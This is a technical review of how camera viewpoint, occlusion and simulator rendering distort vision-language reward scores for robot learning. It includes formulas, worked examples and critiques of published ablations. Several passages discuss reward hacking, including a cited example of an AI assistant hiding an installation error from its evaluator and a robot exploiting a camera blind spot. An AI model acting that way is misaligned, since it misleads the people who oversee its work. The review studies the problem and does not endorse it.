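# How Camera Viewpoint, Occlusion and Rendering Realism Affect Vision-Language Rewards for Robots

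## How a vision-language model scores a robot from camera images

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images and text that can compare a picture with a sentence or answer a question about a video. Since the early 2020s, robotics researchers have used these models to score robots. The model receives camera images of a robot at work and a sentence describing the task, and returns a number for how well the task is going. This score can serve as the reward from which the robot learns. Ideally it would depend only on what has happened, such as whether a cube is in a bowl, but it can also change with the camera's position, what the robot's arm hides from view, and how closely a simulated image resembles a photograph.

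### Rewards, and why they are hard to write by hand

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the robot and its surroundings are in some state: the positions and motions of the arm, the gripper, the cube and anything else that matters. The robot acts, the state changes, and a reward function returns a number. The rule that picks the actions, usually a neural network, is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of the sum

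$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing else in the procedure represents what the designers wanted. A policy that finds a way to collect reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, is a good policy as far as the training is concerned.

Some rewards are easy to write in a simulator because the program stores the state. For a simulated humanoid learning to stand up, the standard reward is based on the height of the body's centre of mass. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) wanted the same humanoid to kneel, do the splits and sit in a lotus position, but the simulator had no reward for these poses. Few people could write a formula over joint angles that defines kneeling,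 though anyone can recognise it at a glance.

A physical robot adds a second difficulty, because no program has access to the cube's true position. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual workarounds, which are labeling each attempt by hand and tuning a brittle reward formula through long trial and error. A vision-language model would instead score each attempt from camera images and a sentence describing the task, without needing the formula or the cube's true position.

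### Four ways to get a score

The simplest method compares one image with one sentence. CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021, has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers (an embedding) of the same length. Training on captioned pictures pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. For a task sentence $l$ and an image $o$, the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

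$$R = \frac{\mathrm{CLIP}_L(l) \cdot \mathrm{CLIP}_I(o)}{\lVert \mathrm{CLIP}_L(l) \rVert \, \lVert \mathrm{CLIP}_I(o) \rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity reaches 1 when the embeddings point the same way. Rocamonde and colleagues trained their humanoid with this similarity as the reward, using sentences as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reward is zero-shot because nobody had trained CLIP for the tasks or as a reward model. The humanoid learned five of eight tasks with a 100% success rate, as judged by one of the researchers. It never learned to cross its arms, and it put its hands on its hips only 64% of the time. Both poses look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP could not distinguish them. Of four CLIP models, only the largest produced a humanoid that knelt.

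A generative model, which writes text, can give the score directly as a number. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used this in a zero-shot method called Generative Value Learning, described in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. They take 30 frames from a clip, show the model the opening frame as 0% complete, and then supply the frames in random order with the task sentence. The model (Gemini 1.5 Pro in most of their experiments) writes a short description of each frame and a completion percentage from 0 to 100. They shuffle the frames because the model gave steadily rising percentages for frames in their natural order, whatever the robot did. Asking about one frame at a time also failed. On RT-1, a set of clips in which people steered the robot, the rank agreement between the model's percentages and the true frame order averaged 0.74 with the full method and −0.08 with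 single frames, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In a newer zero-shot variant, *D&A* (2026), the model first describes what happens in the scene and then grades that description against an explicit rubric, which is meant to stop it from treating every attempt as a success.

Language models are often poor at producing well-calibrated numbers, and Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, avoid the problem by never asking for one. A text generator works by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Their prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks whether the statement is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer "True":

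$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to time } t,\ \text{task}).$$

The value is near 0 when the model confidently answers "True" and more negative when it is less sure. Repeating the query on longer and longer stretches of the clip yields a progress curve. Chen and colleagues also use the answers "Yes" and "No", but only in a separate test of whether a whole attempt succeeded. This reward is also zero-shot, and it is sensitive to prompt format. When they wrapped the same prompt in the layout that chat assistants use, the average rank agreement of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, fell from 0.945 to 0.500.

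The remaining approach is to train a vision-language model for the job. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on more than a million clips from 21 kinds of robot body, including failed attempts. They insert an extra learned token after each frame. A small network takes the model's internal state at that token and assigns probabilities to ten bins between 0 and 1. The progress score is the average of the bin centres, weighted by those probabilities. The score depends only on the current and earlier frames, so it can be computed while the robot is still moving. For a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, the training target at frame $t$ is $t/T$. Most failed attempts have no such target, so the model learns from them by predicting which of two clips does the task better.

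Lee and colleagues' RoboReward models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, give a whole attempt a single score from 1 to 5. Their training set holds about 45,000 scored examples. Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so the team created failures by changing the instruction paired with a video or by cutting the video short. When the larger model provided the reward for reinforcement learning on a physical arm, success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, and at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%. Using human judgements as the reward instead gave 75% and 90%, respectively.

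Liang and colleagues use "zero-shot" for Robometer on unfamiliar tasks to mean that they did no further tuning. Robometer is still a trained reward model, and its million training clips cover a particular range of cameras and scenes.

It is unclear whether training a model specifically to score robots improves its scores. On their own clips, Liang and colleagues measured a correlation between score and elapsed time of 0.94 for Robometer, which is trained for the task, and 0.40 for TOPReward, which is not. On their own benchmark, Chen and colleagues found a correlation with progress of 0.86 for Robometer and 0.92 for TOPReward. Both groups ran TOPReward on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Each method scored higher in its own developers' test, and the difference may come from the clips, the prompt format or something else. *D&A* also claims that its method matches or beats trained models.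 I would not rely on any of these rankings, and they provide little evidence about the effects of cameras.

### The image stands between the state and the score

All four methods share one limitation. Rocamonde and colleagues write the reward as

$$R(s) = \mathrm{VLM}(l, \psi(s)),$$

where $s$ is the state and $\psi$, the observation function, turns a state into an image. The state itself never reaches the model. Whatever the score captures about the cube has to pass through $\psi$.

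On a physical robot, $\psi$ consists of a camera in a certain place, its lens and sensor, and the light in the room. In a simulator, it consists of a virtual camera and a renderer, the program that computes a picture from the stored state. We can write this more fully as $\psi(s; c, g)$, where $c$ is the camera and $g$ is everything else that shapes the pixels. If $c$ or $g$ changes while $s$ stays the same, the image changes, and the score may change too. Two different states can also produce nearly the same image. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cube resting on another cube and a cube standing behind it, which look alike from some angles although only the first is a finished stack.

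Anything other than the state of the task that changes the score is a confound. Three of them matter most here.

Viewpoint is the camera's position, direction and field of view. An outside camera films the robot from a fixed spot at a distance, while a wrist camera is mounted on the robot's hand, so its viewpoint changes as the hand moves. Viewpoint is a confound because it determines which movements visibly change the image. Tu and colleagues point out that a gripper approaching its target may move across one camera's image but almost straight along another's line of sight, where the same progress barely changes the image.

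Occlusion happens when something, very often the robot's own arm, hides a task-relevant object or contact. The model then has to fill in the missing information from earlier frames or from what usually happens. Ma and colleagues' method found almost no order in DROID, a large collection of household robot clips (average rank agreement −0.01). Many of the low-scoring clips they looked at had poor camera angles, or the arm or the object was heavily hidden. This suggests that viewpoint and occlusion lowered the scores, but they did not film the same actions again from a better position, so the effect of the camera cannot be separated from that of clip quality.

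Rendering realism is how closely a simulator's images resemble photographs. Vision-language models learn mostly from pictures on the internet, and a flat-coloured simulated robot on a blank floor looks unlike most of them. This difference between the images a model learned from and the images it receives is called a distribution shift. Rocamonde and colleagues conjectured that CLIP rewards work better in photorealistic scenes because the shift is smaller. Realism is a confound because changing the textures can change the score without changing whether the robot is kneeling.

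Occlusion depends on viewpoint, since moving the camera can uncover the object. An experiment that moves a camera therefore often changes both at once.

### Measuring how wrong a score is

Researchers mostly use two kinds of measure, and a score can do well on one and badly on the other. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted score $\hat{y}_i$ and the true one $y_i$ over $N$ frames or attempts:

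$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|.$$

A lower error is better, but papers measure it on different scales. Lee and colleagues use marks from 1 to 5, on which their best model's error is 0.665, while most others use progress from 0 to 1. There is some evidence that a reward model's accuracy matters for learning. Lee and colleagues trained policies in three simulated tasks on reward models of varying accuracy, and the correlation between accuracy and the resulting performance was 0.83.

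An ordering score measures only whether the predictions rise in the right order. Ma and colleagues introduced one called Value-Order Correlation, a rank correlation between the predicted values and the order of the frames in time. Spearman's version correlates the ranks. Kendall's is the number of pairs of frames in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs when there are no ties. Both range from −1 to 1.

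Suppose a robot puts a cube in a bowl, and five frames show the task 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% done. Two models score the clip (the numbers are invented):

| Frame | True progress | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Kendall's ordering score | | 1.0 | 0.6 |

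Model A's errors are 0.05, 0.15, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75, which average 0.37. It still puts all ten pairs of frames in the right order, so its ordering score is a perfect 1. Model B's average error is a third as large, but it gets two pairs backwards (frames 2 and 3, and frames 4 and 5), so its ordering score is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

Which model makes the better reward depends on how the reward is used. Model A's score is exactly 0.05 plus a fifth of the true progress. If every attempt lasts the same number of steps, that rescaling leaves the best policy unchanged, so the large error does no harm. The error matters if someone compares the score with a fixed threshold, say 0.9 for "finished", because model A's score never exceeds 0.25. It also matters if one camera compresses the scores in this way and another does not, since the same finished task then earns 0.25 from one side of the table and 1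 from the other. An ordering score computed separately for each clip would not detect that difference.

The two measures also diverge on real data, though less dramatically. When Chen and colleagues moved TOPReward from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to the 32-billion one, the ordering score on a large mixed collection of robot clips improved from 0.874 to 0.890, but the mean absolute error worsened from 0.163 to 0.191. Both measures were computed after each clip's scores were rescaled to run from 0 to almost exactly 1. This rescaling cancels any constant that a camera might add to all the scores in a clip, so an unfavourable viewpoint could go unnoticed.

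Another weakness of ordering scores is that a model could ignore the robot, count frames, and still score a perfect 1 on a clip of a successful attempt. Chen and colleagues therefore checked that their reward responds to the instruction. Across 150 successful clips, the average log-probability was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one.

Papers also use the same names for different measures. Liang and colleagues report a "VOC" that is a Pearson correlation, so it depends on how close the relationship is to a straight line as well as on the order. For their Kendall score, they rank whole attempts (failed, suboptimal, successful) by final reward. Tu and colleagues apply Kendall's measure to the time steps of a single clip, where stretches without progress create ties that can keep even a perfect prediction below 1.

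## How viewpoint, occlusion and rendering can each distort a score

With the camera $c$ and the rendering or lighting $g$ written out, the score for state $s$ and task sentence $l$ is

$$\hat{y} = F(s, c, g, l) = \mathrm{VLM}\big(l,\ \psi(s; c, g)\big).$$

We write true progress as $y(s, l)$, including the sentence $l$ because it determines which part of the picture matters. For example, a camera level with the rim of a cup gives plenty of evidence for judging "put the cube beside the cup" but very little for judging "put the cube in the cup".

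Even when the task description stays the same, changing the camera can add the same amount to every score, make a real movement barely visible in the image, or leave the decisive object out of view. Under distribution shift, by contrast, the image contains the evidence but the model misinterprets it. The distinctions matter mainly because the remedies differ.

### A constant offset

Suppose a model gives slightly higher scores to anything that fills more of the frame. As a first approximation $F(s, c) = y(s) + b_c$, where $b_c$ is a constant for each camera. From any one camera the order of the states stays correct. If every attempt lasts $T$ steps, the total reward becomes

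$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t (r_t + b_c) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t + b_c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so it does not change which policy is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) relies on the same fact for rewards learned from human comparisons. In its fixed-length setting, comparisons can determine the total reward only up to a constant, which does not affect the choice of best policy.

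The argument fails when the length of an attempt depends on what the robot does. Suppose an attempt ends when the robot finishes, the reward at each step is the progress score minus 1, and $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 to ignore. One policy finishes in 20 steps with an average progress of 0.5, for a total of −10. Another stays at 0.8 for the full 100 steps, for a total of −20, so the policy that finishes is better by 10. If a different camera adds 0.15 to every score, the totals become −7 and −5, and the policy that never finishes is better. This happens with any offset above 0.125. If the finished robot had stayed in place until step 100 and kept collecting its reward, the totals with the 0.15 offset would have been 5 and −5, and the gap would still be 10.

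Researchers know this problem well from imitation learning, where a classifier that recognises an expert's moves supplies the reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent that goes back to state 1 once collects the reward for the first move twice. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this detour earns less than the direct route only if the first move's reward is below about 2% of the final move's. The ideal classifier gives the two moves 0.30 and 0.48, so the detour earns more. The paper's remedy is to also learn a reward for the state after an attempt ends, which most programs assume is zero.

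*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, isolates the bias. In one pair of tests, every step earns +1 or every step earns −1, and the agent can either move back and forth between two states or end the attempt early, so the sign alone determines which is better. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found the same bias in more complex tasks. With rewards that were always positive, attempts ran to the time limit in every environment and the agent never learned the task. Always-negative rewards did better where finishing the task was the only way to end an attempt. In an environment with several ways to end, they produced shorter attempts but a lower success rate than neutral rewards.

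None of these experiments involved cameras, but the same arithmetic applies to camera effects, and common vision-language rewards already favour long or short attempts without them. A progress score from 0 to 1 is never negative, so it favours long attempts, while TOPReward's log-probability is never positive, so it favours short ones. Rocamonde and colleagues removed this bias when they tested CLIP on balancing a pole on a cart. The standard task ends when the pole falls, so any positive reward would teach the agent to keep it up. They dropped that rule and ran every attempt for 200 steps.

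Rewarding the change in progress, instead of its level, removes most of the offset. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) contains a proof for an added reward of $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, where $\Phi$ is the progress estimate. Over a long attempt the intermediate terms cancel and leave $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no later action can alter. If a camera adds $b_c$ to $\Phi$, the total changes by $-b_c$ for every policy. When attempts can end early, a term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ remains. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard fix of setting $\Phi$ to zero in every state that ends an attempt, so that the offset cancels between policies whatever the attempt's length. Because this added reward doesn't change which policy is best, a separate reward has to define the task. If that reward is a threshold on the same camera's score, the offset comes back.

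Mixing cameras can put attempts in the wrong order even when they are all equally long. Suppose states A and B score 0.40 and 0.60 from camera 1, and 0.65 and 0.85 from camera 2. B is the better state and scores 0.20 higher from either camera. But a pooled ranking would place A from camera 2 (0.65) above B from camera 1 (0.60), and a threshold of 0.62 would accept the first and reject the second. Filtering clips from many laboratories by score carries this risk. Scoring every attempt from both cameras and averaging restores the order (0.525 and 0.725). So does subtracting each camera's score for a common reference state, such as the untouched table, provided the offset between cameras is constant.

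### Movement along the line of sight

In the simplest model of a camera, a point $X$ metres to the side of the lens's axis and $Z$ metres in front of it lands $fX/Z$ pixels from the centre of the image, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 300 pixels, a 4 cm cube on the axis, 1 m away, has an image $300 \times 0.04 / 1 = 12$ pixels wide. If the robot pushes the cube 5 cm sideways, the image shifts by 15 pixels, more than its own width. If the robot pushes it 5 cm directly away from the camera, its image stays in the centre and narrows by only about 0.6 pixels, to $300 \times 0.04 / 1.05 \approx 11.4$.

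For small movements, the ratio between the two is $Z/W$, the distance divided by the object's width, which is 25 here. Smaller objects and more distant cameras increase the ratio. A longer lens doesn't change it, because it enlarges both changes by the same factor.

A cube exactly on the camera's axis is the worst case. For a camera that looks down at the table at 30 degrees, a 5 cm push away along the tabletop moves the cube about 7 pixels up the image. Many outside cameras look down somewhat, so the loss is often partial. The model's resolution also matters. Tu and colleagues use 256 by 256 pixel images, and their model condenses each 32 by 32 pixel square into one visual token. A 15-pixel shift is about half a token's width, while a narrowing of 0.6 pixels is about a fiftieth. The narrowing is still present in the data, but the model would have to distinguish it from ordinary image noise.

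As a result, the progress curve likely goes flat while the robot moves toward or away from the camera. Unlike an offset, this error can't be fixed with one correction per camera, because it depends on the direction of movement. A camera facing the robot from across the table would show a lift clearly and a forward reach poorly. Some finished and unfinished states also look alike, as with the two cubes in the stacking example.

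Knowing the camera's position helps with part of this. A cube that is 12 pixels wide could be 1 m from a camera with a 300-pixel focal length or 1.5 m from one with a 450-pixel focal length, and we can't tell which from the width alone. Tu and colleagues therefore give the model, for each visual token, the line in space along which that part of the image lies. The model can then in principle tell a narrow lens from a nearby object, but it still has to detect the 0.6 pixels.

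### Evidence missing from the image

Now suppose the robot releases the cube near a cup, and the cup hides the spot from the camera. The cube is either in the cup ($y = 1$) or behind it ($y = 0$). Both are equally likely, and both give exactly the same image. Any scorer receives the same input in the two cases and must return the same number $a$. Its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 = \tfrac{1}{4} + \left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2,$$

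which is never below 0.25. Returning random numbers only adds to the error. If the cube is in the cup with probability $p$, the minimum is $p(1-p)$, and the best scorer returns $p$. For any task,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{y} - y)^2\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \text{image})\big].$$

The right-hand side contains nothing about the model. It depends on the camera, the scene and how often each outcome occurs.

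In the even case, mean absolute error is 0.5 for every $a$ between 0 and 1, so a scorer that always reports success does as well as one that always returns 0.5. Mean squared error is 0.5 for the first scorer and 0.25 for the second.

When a view doesn't show enough to judge the task, even the best answer, a progress score of 0.5, can mislead. That score normally means that the task is half done. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 1,117 videos of real robots and labelled each camera view by whether it gave sufficient, partial or insufficient evidence to judge the task. More than a third of the single views did not give sufficient evidence. The team then tested 27 evaluators, including trained reward models and recent general-purpose models, and none could report that evidence was missing. Most of the evaluators that compare two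 images at a time still reported progress when a view showed nothing of the task.

A real scorer's output for the hidden cube depends on which outcome it treats as likely. A model trained mostly on successful attempts may well favor "in the cup". Lang and colleagues analyse the case of a human evaluator who fills in unseen events according to a fixed belief. In their simplest example, a software assistant hides the error message from a failed installation, and an optimistic evaluator assumes the installation succeeded. They prove that, when several states can give the same observation, a policy that maximizes the evaluator's ratings but is not truly optimal will inflate its apparent performance, put effort into making a good impression, or both. A robot could similarly exploit a camera's blind spot.

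In their analysis, an evaluator who knows exactly how the policy behaves gives ratings that are correct on average, even without seeing anything. These ratings would not help a robot much, though, because it would get 0.5 for both the cup and the table behind it and learn nothing about the difference.

### Evidence present but misread

With distribution shift, the error is large even though its lower bound is at or near zero. For example, in Rocamonde and colleagues' simulation of a car on a hill, the car's position is obvious in the plain image, but they could train a policy from CLIP's scores only after adding realistic textures. An unusual camera angle can cause the same problem.

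A simple way to tell whether a model misread an image or the image lacked the evidence is to show the image to people. If they can reliably judge the state, the evidence is there. The view labels of Liang, Lin and colleagues are based on this principle.

Rendering mostly distorts a score by causing the model to misread the image, but it can also remove evidence. A simulator that draws no shadows may produce nearly the same picture for a cube resting on the table and a cube held just above it. More training on such pictures would not supply the missing shadow. Low resolution can likewise remove a thin object or a small gap from the image.

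### Which remedies can work

The four causes respond differently to the usual remedies:

| Cause | Better model | More training | Second camera | Earlier frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | Possibly | Yes, on varied cameras | Only if every attempt uses the same pair | No, they carry the same offset |
| Movement along the line of sight | Partly | Partly, more so with known camera positions | Yes, from the side | A little |
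| Missing evidence | No | No | Yes, if it has a clear view | Yes, if the object was visible then |
| Misreading | Yes | Yes, on similar images | Only if the model reads that view better | Rarely |

The two "No" entries for missing evidence need a qualification. A better model or more training can teach a scorer the right odds, which lowers its error in the cup example from 0.5 to 0.25 but no further. A second camera or an earlier frame can lower the bound itself, because the bound then depends on the variance of $y$ given both images, which can be smaller on average and may be zero. An earlier frame helps if, say, it shows the cube dropping toward the rim, but not if the arm covered the cube throughout.

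Later frames can also help score earlier ones. *ARS* (2026), a system that scores recorded attempts, gives the example of a grasp that looks secure, which only lifting the object can confirm. A system that relies on later frames can relabel recorded data but cannot guide a robot while it is still moving.

Liang, Lin and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence for the table. For every second of video in which the true progress changed, they asked whether each evaluator's score moved in the right direction. Their measure, Macro-F1, averages the accuracy on rises and on falls, and 1 is perfect. They compared sufficient and reduced views of the same moments in the same attempts:

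| Evaluator | Sufficient view | Reduced view |
|---|---|---|
| RynnValue, 4 billion parameters | 0.572 | 0.450 |
| RynnValue, 8 billion parameters | 0.570 | 0.441 |
| Robometer, 4 billion parameters | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 |
| SOLE-R1, 8 billion parameters | 0.494 | 0.498 |

Nearly every evaluator did worse on the reduced view, though SOLE-R1 was one of two exceptions among the single-camera evaluators. Doubling the size of RynnValue made no visible difference, and much more capable general-purpose models lost about as much as the small ones. Extra cameras helped. The 4-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0, which compares a before and an after picture, scored 0.483 with one camera and 0.569 with several, while the 8-billion version scored only 0.476 with one. All five models with separate inputs for each camera did better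 with a reduced view plus two others than with the sufficient view alone.

This fits the prediction that recovering hidden evidence requires another view, but does not prove it. Reduced views often come from odd angles, so some of the loss may come from misreading the image rather than from missing evidence. The measure also counts an unchanged score as an error, even when the image shows nothing useful and leaving the score unchanged is sensible.

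The way a model receives its views also matters. Flora-Rewarder, which received its views tiled into one picture, did slightly worse with more views (0.524) than with fewer (0.541). For models that take each view as a separate input, swapping which camera came first changed the predicted direction more often than rerunning the same input did. *Multiview Progress Prediction of Robot Activities* (2026) reports that combining three cameras, on a robot's head and arms, clearly beat single views, partly because the robot's own body blocks any single camera's view.

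The simplest way to use two cameras is late fusion, which scores each video separately and averages the results. This can do harm when one camera has no useful view. If attempts A and B score 0.40 and 0.60 from a clear camera and both score 0.50 from a blocked one, their averages are 0.45 and 0.55. B still ranks higher, but the gap is half as large, so random noise can more easily reverse the order.

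### How much of the variation comes from the camera

If every camera films every state, the variance of the scores splits exactly in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}_c[\hat{y} \mid s]\big)}_{\text{between states}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}_c(\hat{y} \mid s)\big]}_{\text{within a state}}.$$

The between-state part is how much scores differ from one state to another after averaging over cameras. The within-state part is how much scores differ between cameras viewing the same state, and it would be zero for a perfect scorer. Tu and colleagues report the within-state part as a standard deviation, which they call cross-view spread.

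For cameras 1 and 2 above, the average scores of A and B are 0.525 and 0.725, which gives a between-state variance of 0.0100. Within each state, the two cameras' scores are 0.125 above and below the average, which gives a within-state variance of 0.0156. The camera therefore accounts for 61% of the total variance, even though each camera ranks the two states correctly.

If the blocked camera, which scores everything at 0.50, replaces camera 2, both parts of the variance are 0.0025. The cross-view spread falls from 0.125 to 0.05, so the scores look more consistent by this measure even though one camera is now useless. A model that returned 0.50 for every image would have no spread. Spread is therefore informative only alongside the between-state variance or the error against true progress.

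The within-state variance itself has two parts. The offset is the variance of the cameras' average scores, and the rest is interaction, meaning that the camera changes the *differences* between states. The within-state variance is all offset for cameras 1 and 2, and all interaction for the clear and blocked pair. Subtracting a constant for each camera can remove the offset but not the interaction. Line-of-sight movement, occlusion and misreading can all produce interaction, so they cannot be told apart from the variance alone.

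All these shares also depend on which cameras and states the experimenter chose. Adding a few extreme camera angles would usually raise the within-state share even with the same model, so percentages from studies with different cameras are not comparable.

### What an experiment would have to show

If offsets dominate, the ordering score should be high for each camera but drop when scores from several cameras are ranked together, and adjusting each camera's scores by a constant should restore it. If line-of-sight movement dominates, errors should cluster in the phases when the gripper moves toward or away from the camera, and a camera a quarter-turn around the table should produce errors in different phases. If evidence is missing, errors should cluster where the arm or another object covers the target, larger models should make the same errors, and a clear second view should remove them.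 If the model misreads the image, new textures or a better model should change the errors even when the camera stays in place.

The size of these effects has to be measured for each model. An offset could be 0.02 or 0.30, and it may not be constant. A model might recover depth from shadows or ignore them. The causes are also hard to test separately, because moving a camera usually changes the offset, the geometry, the occlusion and the familiarity of the picture together. A simulator makes this easier because it can freeze the state and change only the textures or only the camera. The closest equivalent on a physical robot is several synchronized cameras, whose views still differ in more than one way.

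The analysis also assumes a fixed set of states, but a robot's actions during training determine which states it visits. That blind spot does no harm if the robot never drops the cube behind the cup, but a robot that finds it early may collect a high reward there and never learn to use the cup.

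## Agents trained on the reward under different renderings and cameras

To test whether a robot reaches the states that its reward model misjudges, researchers can train an agent on the reward, then change the rendering or camera and retrain from scratch. Few teams have tried this because each condition requires a full training run. The best-known attempt is still the 2023 work with CLIP.

### The car on the hill

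MountainCar is a standard test for learning algorithms in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to reach a flag at the top. The usual program draws the scene as a plain diagram. Rocamonde and colleagues made a second version of the same task with textures on the mountain and the car, which brought the image closer to their prompt, "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag".

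Before training anything, the researchers plotted CLIP's score against the car's position along the hill. With the plain drawing, the score peaked in roughly the right place, near the flag, but the rest of the curve was badly shaped. A learning agent starts in the valley, and an uneven curve there gives it little idea which moves help. With textures, the curve rose well towards the flag, but only when the researchers also gave CLIP a baseline prompt, "a car in the mountain", which describes the scene without the goal.

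The baseline prompt works through geometry. Let $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the image, each scaled to length 1. Draw a straight line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$, and let $\mathbf{p}$ be the point on it closest to $\mathbf{s}$. Their reward rearranges to

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert \mathbf{p} - \mathbf{g} \rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)^2 \lVert \mathbf{s} - \mathbf{p} \rVert^2\Big).$$

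The first squared distance measures how far the image is from the goal along the line that separates "a car in the mountain" from "a car at the peak". The second measures the distance in everything else about the image, such as the drawing style. With $\alpha = 0$ both count fully and the formula reduces to ordinary cosine similarity. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the second counts only a quarter as much, and with $\alpha = 1$ it drops out. Raising $\alpha$ therefore reduces the effect of rendering quirks that push images off the line, but not of those that push images along it.

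For larger $\alpha$, the score in the textured version resembled the slope of the hill. Agents trained on this version succeeded 100% of the time for most values of $\alpha$, while training on the plain drawing failed.

This is strong evidence that the rendering decided the outcome, because the physics and the goal stayed the same. It is weaker evidence for the conjecture about photorealism. The textures made the scene look more like a photograph, but they also made it look more like the mountain named in the prompt, since a bare curve does not look much like a mountain in any style. A cartoon mountain would have helped separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

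### The kneeling humanoid

The humanoid experiment asks a similar question of a robot body, and adds the camera. The simulator's default camera moves with the robot, which made some of the poses impossible to judge. Rocamonde and colleagues fixed it in place, tilted slightly down, and recoloured the body and the background to look more realistic. For one task, kneeling, they then measured what the changes had contributed:

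| | Original camera, moving with the robot | Fixed camera, tilted down |
|---|---|---|
| Original look | 36% | no result |
| Realistic colours | 91% | 100% |

They concluded that the colours were critical and that the camera gave a modest improvement. The first conclusion seems right for the original camera, where recolouring the scene raised success by 55 percentage points. The second depends on the order in which they made the changes. Success was already 91% when they moved the camera, so the move could add at most 9 points, and it added all 9.

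The missing result, for the new camera with the original look, would have settled this. If it had been about 40%, most of the improvement would be due to the colours. If it had been 95%, either change alone would have been enough, and "critical" would be the wrong word for the colours. The three available results don't favour either possibility.

The ablation (an experiment that removes changes one at a time) also covers only one pose, kneeling. Kneeling was evidently learnable from the moving camera, at 91%, but the researchers changed the camera because other poses were not easy to judge from it. The camera's effect on those poses could be much larger. The researchers had also tuned the learning algorithm's settings on kneeling, which may have made that task unusually forgiving.

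The measurement is rough. One of the researchers watched the attempts and sorted each into one of five groups, according to whether the robot knelt for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 of its 100 steps. An attempt counted as a success if the robot knelt at least half the time, though a caption elsewhere in the paper requires more than half. With so few groups, counting the middle one as a success or a failure could noticeably change the success rates. The researchers acknowledge that the protocol is basic and may be biased. A lenient rater would not produce a gap of 55 points but could produce one of 9.

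Luck in training is another source of uncertainty. For their main results, the team kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) that earned the highest CLIP reward across four training runs, and rated 100 attempts from it. If they did the same for the ablation, each percentage describes one selected policy and doesn't show how much the runs varied. That variation can be large. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid to run, adding scores from one fixed camera to the usual task reward, and three training runs averaged 611 points out of 1,000 with a standard deviation of 294. I would treat the colour effect as real and the camera effect as unmeasured.

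The 36% is also hard to interpret. CLIP may have scored all poses about equally in the original scene, leaving the agent nothing to learn from, or it may have preferred a pose other than kneeling. The plotted curves distinguish these cases for MountainCar, but there is no such plot for the humanoid in the original scene.

### Do newer models still need realistic pictures?

Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger models to overcome most of the limits they found, including those from unrealistic scenes. Their evidence was that only the largest of their four CLIP models had taught the humanoid to kneel. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind found a similar trend in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*. They trained agents in a simulated home on CLIP rewards, and as they increased the model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, both reward accuracy and the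 agents' true performance improved.

However, a larger model's better overall performance does not show that it is less sensitive to rendering. Testing that would require training agents under both the plain and the realistic look with models of several sizes, and checking whether the gap shrinks as the models get larger. Neither team did this. The three small CLIP models would not have been useful in such a test, because agents trained with them never knelt, so their performance could not drop any further.

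Nobody seems to have repeated the MountainCar or the kneeling ablation with a model from 2025 or 2026, although a repeat could easily be in an appendix. In the closest recent work, Luo and colleagues trained humanoids from each of four fixed viewpoints and found that the best one depended on the task, but they did not vary the scene's appearance.

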